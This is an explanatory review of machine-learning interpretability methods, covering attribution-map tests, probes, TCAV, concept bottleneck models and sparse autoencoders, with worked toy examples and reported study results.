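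They also tested the methods by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measuring how far the output fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Several of the team had a stake in the debate because they had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that scores badly under randomisation. Their point about noise still holds, because it follows from the similarity formula. They accept that an explanation should change when the model does, but recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check.

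### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A map can depend on the model's weights and still mislead people about what would happen if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

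Suppose a risk score depends on a single blood test, the patient's reading is 3 and the baseline is 0. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at a reading of 3. In model B, it rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at a reading of 2, then falls to 1 at a reading of 3. Both models' outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline, so completeness requires an attribution of +1 in each case. But a slightly higher reading would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B, so a doctor who takes +1 to mean that higher readings increase the score will be wrong about model B.

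The theorems need two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the patient's value and follow joined straight segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, any attribution score can occur with any model behaviour near the patient's value. So no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing for every possible model. This holds both for judging whether raising an input would raise the output and for judging whether the output responds to that input at all.

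This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often real training produces something like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed individual inputs by up to a tenth of their range. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effects little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments changed single pixels, whereas people read maps by region, so their results are weaker evidence about the maps a radiologist would see.

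The theorems leave many cases open. Most methods describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient correctly describes how a model responds to a small enough change in its input. The theorems don't cover gradient × input or Grad-CAM because their scores need not add up to the change in output, but that doesn't make these methods reliable.

Someone with a specific question can also skip attribution and query the model directly, changing the input many times and recording the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries about ten pixels of a watermark would detect over 90% of models that respond to it, without false alarms, as long as the output cannot change too abruptly. Lapuschkin, DeGrave and their colleagues made far fewer queries of this kind when they edited tags and letters, and somebody had to suspect the right region first.

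### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests measure whether high-scoring regions affect the model's output. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts first, which should make the output fall quickly. An insertion test starts with the content hidden and restores the highest-scoring parts first, which should make the output recover quickly.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) applies deletion to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. It removes all 196 patches one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measures the gap between the two curves. On ImageNet, its new method scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an older method, attention rollout. For the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that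 its method beat the simpler version in all 40 tests on two sets of questions, by 11% on average across its tests of this kind. Both results come from the papers that introduced the winning methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that reason about images and text, also ranks its own method first. On correctly answered questions, the method scored 0.60 for insertion, while seven others scored between 0.49 and 0.56. The scores hardly changed when the model's answer was wrong, which is more useful to a developer because that is when an explanation is most needed.

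Two tests of the same attribution map can give conflicting results. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested two attribution methods on a plant disease classifier. With either method, restoring pixels in the order of their scores recovered the prediction slightly faster than restoring them at random. But removing the highest-scoring pixels first reduced the prediction more slowly than removing pixels at random. The paper's explanation is that the leaf fills most of the picture, so plenty of evidence remains after a compact region is removed.

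Random holes in a picture may also distort the classifier's prediction for reasons unrelated to disease. To address this, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of altering the input and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. Ordinary models often lack this training, so their output on a damaged picture may be poor evidence of how they treat an intact one.

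A method that works on one type of model may fail on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, all designed before 2025. With ResNet-50, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside a box around the object in 98% of images. With EfficientViT-B2, a more recent transformer, it did so in only 55%, compared with 61% for a random point. When the methods were ranked separately on each classifier, the correlation between two classifiers' rankings averaged only 0.35.

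Nishankar and colleagues also scored six of the methods against the exact outline of the object. No method's maps placed more than 60% of their total score on the object on average, compared with 18% for a random map. Scores outside the object aren't necessarily a fault in the map, because a faithful map should highlight the background if the classifier relies on it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, avoided this difficulty by controlling what their models could learn. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs. One group of models saw a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second saw it on half of each, and a third never saw it in training. The first group used the watermark. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

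The maps barely reflected this difference. On test images with the watermark, all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average score, whichever group the model came from. In a comparison of the first two groups, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 61% and 70% of the variation in that area's relative score, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

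So a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a model relies on it, which weakens the case for using such maps to look for unknown shortcuts. But the study did not include Grad-CAM, and it ignored the signs of the scores, even though those signs had carried much of the information about the model in the randomisation tests. Despite these limits, it is the most direct of these tests because the team knew what each group had been able to learn.

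### Where the model looked and what it found

Suppose a map passes every test and correctly highlights a patch at the edge of the lung. The model might be responding to the patch's paleness, texture or blurred border, or to a rib that crosses it, and the radiologist would see the same highlight in each case. She needs to know which it was, because if the model relies on paleness alone, a change in exposure could produce the same answer in a healthy patient.

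Some properties, such as brightness, cover the whole picture, so there is no region to highlight. Clark and colleagues also trained models to distinguish animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and lightening half of the vehicle pictures. Performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the answer, so the models had learned to use it. The team had to separate lightness from colour before a method could score brightness. Even then, for most methods, the score depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the model had learned.

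Grad-CAM comes closer to identifying a property because it starts with separate feature maps, but it then adds them together. The corner of the X-ray scored 4 because the letter shapes and the bright spot contributed 2 each, and it would have scored the same if the letter shapes had contributed all 4. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine the feature maps before Grad-CAM adds them and find out what each one responds to.

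## Testing for concepts that people supply

To find out what a detector responds to, a developer can start with a list of human concepts and look for each one inside the model. She might compare the detector's activations with regions that people have outlined, train a small classifier to read the concept from a whole layer, or measure how the output changes as the activations move towards the concept. She can also build a new model that has to use the concepts.

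### Matching detectors to outlined regions

Network dissection suits the feature maps of an image classifier. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, collected pictures labelled with more than a thousand concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. They ran the pictures through a classifier and marked the locations where each detector's activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared the marked regions with the regions that people had labelled, using a score called intersection over union:

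IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them, each added up over all the pictures

If a detector marks 40 pixels of an X-ray, a radiologist outlines an opacity of 60 pixels, and 20 pixels are in both, the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a detector as matching a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04, and labelled it with the concept that scored highest. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each would pass with eight pixels in common. But the 0.5% cut-off also keeps scores low. If a concept covers 10% of the total area and a detector marks 0.5% of the total area, all inside the concept, the IoU is only 0.05.

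People who looked at the marked patches accepted 71% of the labels for the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The vocabulary had few words for the simple patterns that layer detects, and a detector for something outside the vocabulary scores badly even if its meaning is clear.

Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 detectors of one layer, replacing each detector with a weighted combination of all of them. They then found 80% fewer different concepts. A matching change to the next layer would have left every answer the same, as with the readable and muddled pneumonia networks. This suggests that training often gives single neurons more recognisable meanings than random directions have.

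*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that overlap does not show whether a detector plays the role of the concept in the model's computation. The overlap score is therefore evidence that the label is correct, but not that the model relies on the concept.

### Reading a concept with a probe

A concept may involve many neurons, so a probe uses all the activations of a layer at once. The developer runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, and trains a small classifier on them without changing the model. The simplest kind is linear:

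probability that the concept is present = *σ*(*w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*)

Here *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. In the toy pneumonia network, a probe with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1.5 identifies every patient with asthma.

A more complicated probe might learn the concept from its training examples without finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might always get the tag for an adverb, for example. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word, so its success shows how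 much it can memorise:

selectivity = accuracy on the real concept − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real concept, but the one with 1,000 neurons could memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about ELMo.

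A control probe should be able to use the same shortcuts as the real probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning would succeed. Success was more common early in the chain, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes for the main layers beat their controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

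*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. The activations themselves may contain what the task needs, such as the identity of each word. The paper's own probing method reached 74% on random part-of-speech tags. That score would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had shown the opposite.

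Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the concept. In the altered pneumonia network, the risk score doesn't depend on asthma, but the two neurons are unchanged, so the asthma probe works as well as it did in the original. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same thing in real models. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help. A probe still detected tense in one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

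Much of the information about tense came from the word representations the models started with. Without these, the probes reached only about 63%, but again it made little difference whether tense had been useful in training. In a simpler experiment, the models had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half the strings at random, and a probe detected it well above chance.

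Removing a concept from a model's activations is a better test of whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of the language model BERT, deleted the direction it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how accurately BERT predicted words. A probe had found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting this information changed word prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe had identified broad parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and deleting that information reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%.

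In that experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so the model may make slight use of it. Deletion can also do a lot of damage unrelated to the concept being tested. To remove grammatical relations, the team had to delete 738 directions, and deleting 738 random ones reduced word-prediction accuracy to 12%.

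### Testing the output's sensitivity to a concept

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept, without deleting anything. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* so that people with little technical training can define a concept by choosing examples. For "striped", they might collect 30 pictures of striped objects and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector *v* has length 1 and points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped examples.

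The gradient ∇*f* shows how the output for a class, such as "zebra", responds to each activation. Combining it with *v* gives the rate at which the output changes along the concept direction:

sensitivity for image *x*: *S*(*x*) = ∇*f*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*

TCAV score = number of images in the class with *S*(*x*) above 0 / number of images in the class

Kim and colleagues tested the method on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the caption was right. They measured how much each network relied on the picture by its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely followed this measure. Fifty people also looked at attribution maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time,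 when guessing would give 50%.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the chest X-ray model uses the scanner's marker. She fits a direction that separates X-rays with the marker from those without it, then tests 100 X-rays of patients with pneumonia. The pneumonia output rises along this direction for 78 of them. She repeats the procedure many times, fitting directions to randomly chosen sets of images instead. Along these random directions, the output rises for an average of 52 X-rays, with a standard deviation of 10.

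The marker's score is (78 − 52)/10 = 2.6 standard deviations above the random average. If the random scores follow a bell curve, only about one random direction in 200 would score at least as high. Without that assumption, the average and standard deviation guarantee only that at most 13% would. Comparing the 78 with coin tosses instead would make the developer far too confident, because a hundred tosses give 50 heads on average with a standard deviation of 5, which would put the marker 5.6 standard deviations above average.

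So she has reasonable evidence that the output is more sensitive to this direction than to most random ones. The evidence is weaker if she tried many concepts and reported the best. With 20 irrelevant concepts, the chance that at least one would reach 78 by luck is about 9%, even if the bell curve assumption holds.

A single score also doesn't show that the direction is stable. Kim and colleagues typically refit the direction 500 times with different random images and test whether the average score differs from 50%. This exposes a direction that scores 90% in one run and 30% in the next. But in the invented case, an average of 52% across 500 random directions would also differ significantly from 50%, so the developer should also compare the marker's scores with those of the random directions.

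TCAV counts only whether the output rises, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one, and the 78 does not mean that the marker accounts for 78% of the diagnosis. The score also describes the effect of small changes in the activations, and erasing a whole marker from an image could have a different effect. The developer still has to edit the images to find out whether the marker changes diagnoses.

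The TCAV score can even be misleading about whether the model uses a concept, because the direction that best identifies the concept may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. In the toy pneumonia network, the direction that best separates patients with and without asthma is +2 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, but having asthma adds 2 to the first neuron and 1 to the second. Asthma therefore doesn't change the altered risk score, which is twice the second activation minus the first. Yet a step of +2 and −1 lowers the risk score by 4 for every patient, because the step also moves the patient away from "over 65". The TCAV score would be 0, the most negative result possible, even though asthma has no effect on the risk score.

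### How the examples define the concept

TCAV defines the marker only by the developer's examples. At the first hospital, 410 of the 500 X-rays with a marker also show an opacity, compared with 90 of the 500 without a marker. A direction fitted to these images may represent the opacity as much as the marker, and a score of 78 could then be a sign that the model works as intended.

The developer can check by refitting the direction with 90 images of each kind: both signs, opacity only, marker only and neither. The opacity is then equally common in images with and without the marker. If the score falls to around 52, the first direction was probably tracking the opacity. The images without the concept matter as much as those with it, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) includes both in its definition of the method.

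Kim and colleagues found signs of this dependence when they used concept directions to sort new pictures. A direction fitted to pictures of chief executives ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes, perhaps because executives wear suits. This check needs no further training, and anyone can see whether the wrong pictures come first.

The examples people supply can also reveal a real problem in a model. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm when it predicted grade 1, although doctors associate that type with a higher grade. The model also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. This is only one expert's opinion, but she could understand the result and connect it with a known error.

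### Making the model use the concepts

With probes and TCAV, somebody has to establish separately that a finished model relies on the concept. A concept bottleneck model makes reliance part of the design. It first computes a score for each named concept, then computes the output from those scores alone:

concept scores: (*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) = *g*(*x*)

output = *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ + *b*

In the classic design, people label the concepts in every training image. A radiologist can then see how much "opacity" contributed to a diagnosis by multiplying its score by its weight, and can change a score she thinks is wrong.

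The output depends on the number called "opacity", but that number may also encode other information. Suppose it is 0.9 for X-rays with an opacity and a marker, 0.6 for those with only an opacity, 0.4 for those with only a marker and 0.1 for those with neither. A radiologist who takes any score above 0.5 to mean an opacity will always be right. But the marker also raises the score, which in turn raises the predicted risk of pneumonia. This effect is called leakage. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would prevent it in this example, but would also discard real uncertainty about faint opacities.

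Using more concepts allows more leakage. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, explain that when a model has about as many concept scores as the original layer has activations, its last step can recover nearly all the information in those activations. One sign of leakage is that accuracy hardly changes when random words replace the concepts.

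De Santis and colleagues tested random words as concepts in an existing method for identifying bird species, which had assigned each concept to certain species and labelled it only in pictures of those species. With random words, the method nearly matched the accuracy of the unrestricted model while using only one or two words per prediction. A word labelled only in pictures of one species is almost another name for that species. When they labelled every picture for every concept, accuracy fell substantially for both real concepts and random words.

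### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable by design. She reasons that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some inputs, because if it always agreed with the model, people could use the explanation instead. She also argues that interpretable models are not generally less accurate, especially on records whose entries already mean something. In her best-known example, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. If many models fit the same data equally well, there is a fair chance that one of them is simple.

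Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that models should build each prediction directly from its explanation, because an attribution map made afterwards can highlight plausible tissue even when a cancer detector relies on an artefact. Their network calculates a coefficient for each pixel of an image, multiplies it by the pixel's value and adds up the results. But one version classified pictures of simple shapes accurately while its coefficients located the shapes hardly better than chance, so being able to follow the final sum isn't enough. They are also wary of concept-based models, because labelling learned features involves subjective judgement.

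Kim and colleagues object that switching to an interpretable model may be expensive for someone who already has a black box that works well. For images, accuracy is a more serious problem. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that a bottleneck may predict less accurately than a black box if the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds that people and language models usually draw up the list without consulting the training data, so it can also include distinctions that the image model can hardly make. De Santis and colleagues found that language models had suggested "warm to the touch" as a concept for photographs of skin lesions.

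### Concepts drawn from the model itself

De Santis and colleagues tried to solve the vocabulary problem by taking the concepts from the black-box model itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features. They then gave GPT-4.1 ten images that activated each feature and ten that did not, and asked it to name the feature. GPT-4.1 also marked each named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and the team trained a concept bottleneck on these labels.

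To limit leakage, they adjusted the last step until, averaged over images and classes, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. The best earlier bottleneck in this table met the same limit:

| Test | Black box | New method | Best earlier bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
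| Skin lesions, averaged over the seven types | 75.4% | 70.1% | 64.6% |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method is clearly better than the earlier ones, but its accuracy is between 3 and 7 percentage points lower than the black box's. For skin lesions, that is about 7 more errors in every 100 images. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis acknowledges that black-box models "still outperform ours". Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth keeping, though, because these tests used images from the same collections as the training data, where a shortcut such as the ink around skin lesions can raise a black box's score.

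The bottleneck can make an individual error easier to trace. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the team set that concept to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis.

Leakage remained a problem. On the bird pictures, the model was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when it used three to five per prediction, but about equally accurate with either when it used ten or more. Even under the strictest limits, random words gave much better accuracy than guessing.

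The names may also be wrong. GPT-4.1 gave some skin features names related to skin tone, probably because the highlighting drew attention to the skin around the lesion. De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis, so they trained a new layer to recognise the named concept instead of using the extracted feature directly. The layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels fairly well, but those labels could be consistently wrong. It is still unclear how the layer recognises each concept, so a score called "ovoid nests" could depend on a shortcut.

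## Extracting features that nobody specified

A developer who searches a model for named concepts will miss any feature that isn't on her list. De Santis and colleagues avoided this by extracting features from the model first and naming them afterwards. To do the same, she can study neurons one at a time, often by generating an input that strongly activates each one, or she can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find directions in the model's activations. Researchers dispute whether SAEs find features that the model uses, and since October 2026 they have also argued about whether single neurons were interpretable all along.

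### Generating an input for a neuron

Feature visualisation starts with an image of random noise and changes it in small steps that raise the activation of one neuron:

new image = old image + step size × ∂(activation)/∂(image)

For a neuron that computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere. Following it among inputs of length 1 leads to about (0.89, 0.45), which is proportional to the neuron's weights. For a neuron in a deep layer, the result might look like a wheel or a floppy ear. On its own, the procedure tends to produce fine-grained static, so developers usually add a penalty for images that look too unlike photographs.

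The procedure also works for combinations of neurons. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes maps of such combinations, built from hundreds of thousands of examples. In a map comparing frying pans with woks, the classifier appeared to associate woks with noodles. Adding noodles to the corner of a frying pan image made the classifier label it a wok 45% of the time. Someone listing concepts in advance for telling the pans apart would probably have left out noodles.

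The generated image shows only what activates the neuron most. If a neuron reaches 3 for a lung opacity and 10 for some pattern that no X-ray contains, the visualisation will show the pattern. Geirhos and colleagues built networks that behave like this in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) by adding a circuit that distinguishes photographs from generated images. The neuron still responded to photographs much as before, but its visualisation showed a decoy the team had chosen. They also found that unmodified networks process generated images differently from photographs. So an auditor who doesn't trust the developer shouldn't rely on visualisations, and an honest developer should compare them with real images that activate the neuron both strongly and weakly.

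### Three features in two neurons

Visualising neurons is also of little use if the model's features don't correspond to individual neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this can happen without superposition. In the toy pneumonia network, for example, both neurons are polysemantic even though the network has no more features than neurons.

The smallest useful example of superposition has three features and two neurons. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

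- *d*₁ = (1, 0)
- *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds together the directions of the active features. Its activations can be negative, as in many language models. To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero.

| Active features | Activations | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
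|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the first feature is active, the totals for the other two are −0.5 each, which become zero, so the readings are exactly right. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer looks as if none were active.

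Whether superposition benefits the model depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active half the time, the readings are wrong on half of all inputs. Superposition is therefore most useful for rare features, and language has many of them. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

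### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

To undo the packing, an SAE uses the activations *h* to compute a strength *z* for every feature on its list, then rebuilds the activations from the strengths:

rebuilt *h* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training adjusts the constant *b*, the directions *d* and the calculation of the strengths to minimise a combination of two costs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the common form:

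loss = average of [(distance between *h* and rebuilt *h*)² + *λ* × penalty for active features]

The penalty is often the sum of the strengths, weighted by *λ*. In the example, features 1 and 2 together put the layer at (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 rebuild that point exactly. So do strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel. The penalty is 2*λ* for the first description and 5*λ* for the second, so the SAE selects the first. This correctly gives features 1 and 2 a strength of 1 each, whereas the direct readings gave 0.5 for both.

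The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If feature 1 is active alone with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − *z*₁)² + *λz*₁, which is lowest at *z*₁ = 1 − *λ*/2. If *λ* is 0.2, the SAE's value for the feature is 0.9 instead of 1. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features for each input.

The developer has to choose a layer, the data, the length of the list and *k* or *λ*, and a bad choice can ruin the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data generated from 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with *k* at 20, but only 23.4% with *k* at 50. The true features of a real model are unknown, so the developer can't check the result this way.

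The method became popular through two rounds of work at Anthropic. In 2023, researchers there studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE with 4,096 features had separate features for properties such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, and people found its features easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs with up to 34 million features to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the team held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

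These SAEs left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and about two thirds of the features on the longest list were never active in a large sample of text. What an SAE misses can matter a lot to the model's performance. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq gives a rough estimate, extrapolated from general scaling curves, that a language model that has to continue from an SAE's rebuilt activations usually predicts no better than a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Chris Olah, who led the *Zoom In* work and now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has worried about the same gap. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

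### Tests against random weights and random directions

An SAE that finds what a model learned should do worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested attribution maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on several random versions of each model. In one, they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the mean and variance of the original weights. In another, they kept the learned representations of words and replaced everything else. A third was the model before training.

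A language model described each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used the description to predict which words activated the feature. In the larger models, prediction scores were often similar for the trained and random versions. Scores were close to guessing only in a control where each word got a new random representation every time it appeared. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the random models about as well as those of the trained ones. A random model can't predict text, so a feature can be easy to describe even when it plays no part in any useful computation.

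Features from trained and random models did differ on one measure. Heap and colleagues recorded whether each feature responded to a single word (or part of a word) or to many different ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as expected if the model builds up abstract ideas. In random models, features in every layer mostly responded to one or a few words, and this simplicity is why they could be described.

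A random model may preserve patterns already present in text, and an SAE could describe those patterns accurately. Heap and colleagues accept this, and call the usual scores useful but insufficient. They also mention contrary earlier results. Description scores distinguished trained from random models in Anthropic's one-layer network, and SAEs trained on chess games extracted considerably more structure from trained models than from random ones.

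In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed either the features' directions or their pattern of activity at random values and trained only the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe had to read known concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when features were edited to change the model's output. On artificial data, ordinary SAEs explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the true features.

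The artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations, and the small gaps on real models don't show that the trained features are wrong. But if random directions score 0.87, a score of 0.90 is very little evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. A developer who reports such a score should also report the score for random directions.

### Features that depend on the list

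Features also change with the length of the list. In the toy example, let feature 1 be "asthma" and feature 2 "over 65". For an older patient with asthma, the layer is at (0.5, 0.87), and describing this point takes both features, with a penalty of 2*λ*. A longer list has room for a fourth direction that points to (0.5, 0.87), so the SAE can describe the patient with one feature, "asthma and over 65", and a penalty of *λ*. If there are enough such patients, training will probably add this feature.

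The "asthma" feature would then be inactive for every older patient with asthma, although the model still represents their asthma. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this absorption, because a more specific feature has taken over part of a general one. An auditor who saw the inactive "asthma" feature could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had ignored the patient's asthma.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of dependence in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing SAEs of different sizes. Some features in the larger SAEs carried information that the smaller ones had missed, while others were finer versions of features already there. They also trained a second SAE on the directions that a first had found, and it split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist" and "Germany". So an SAE's features aren't necessarily the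 smallest parts, and a larger SAE doesn't just add features that a smaller one missed.

SAEs trained with the same settings can still learn different features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random seed. Only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. The other 70% could be real features that one run found and another missed, or arbitrary ways of dividing up the activations, and it isn't possible to determine which from a single run.

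### What remains of the case for SAEs

Defenders of SAEs mostly reply that their usefulness depends on what a developer wants them for. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, separate four goals: recovering the true features, describing a feature correctly, identifying what the model uses, and getting a practical task done. An SAE that succeeds at one of these may fail at another.

For concepts that people can already name, SAEs often compete with simpler methods. One benchmark tested ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding the difference between average activations for different languages scored 84.5, while doing the same with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. In classification, SAE features looked better than the original activations in one study, but the advantage shrank considerably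 in another that used a stronger probe on the original activations.

SAEs are better suited to finding features that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found additional curve detectors in the network that Olah and colleagues had studied by hand, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to understand. People could check these results against years of earlier work on that network. In a less familiar network, an SAE feature is a suggestion about where to look, and the developer should at least check whether it reappears when the SAE is trained with a different random seed and a different number of features.

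### Cammarata's case for neurons

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata says that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and helped to popularise the idea of superposition, but now argues that he and others misread the evidence for arbitrary packing of features into neurons. If he is right, developers could study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them. That would also suit the business of Goodfire, where he works.

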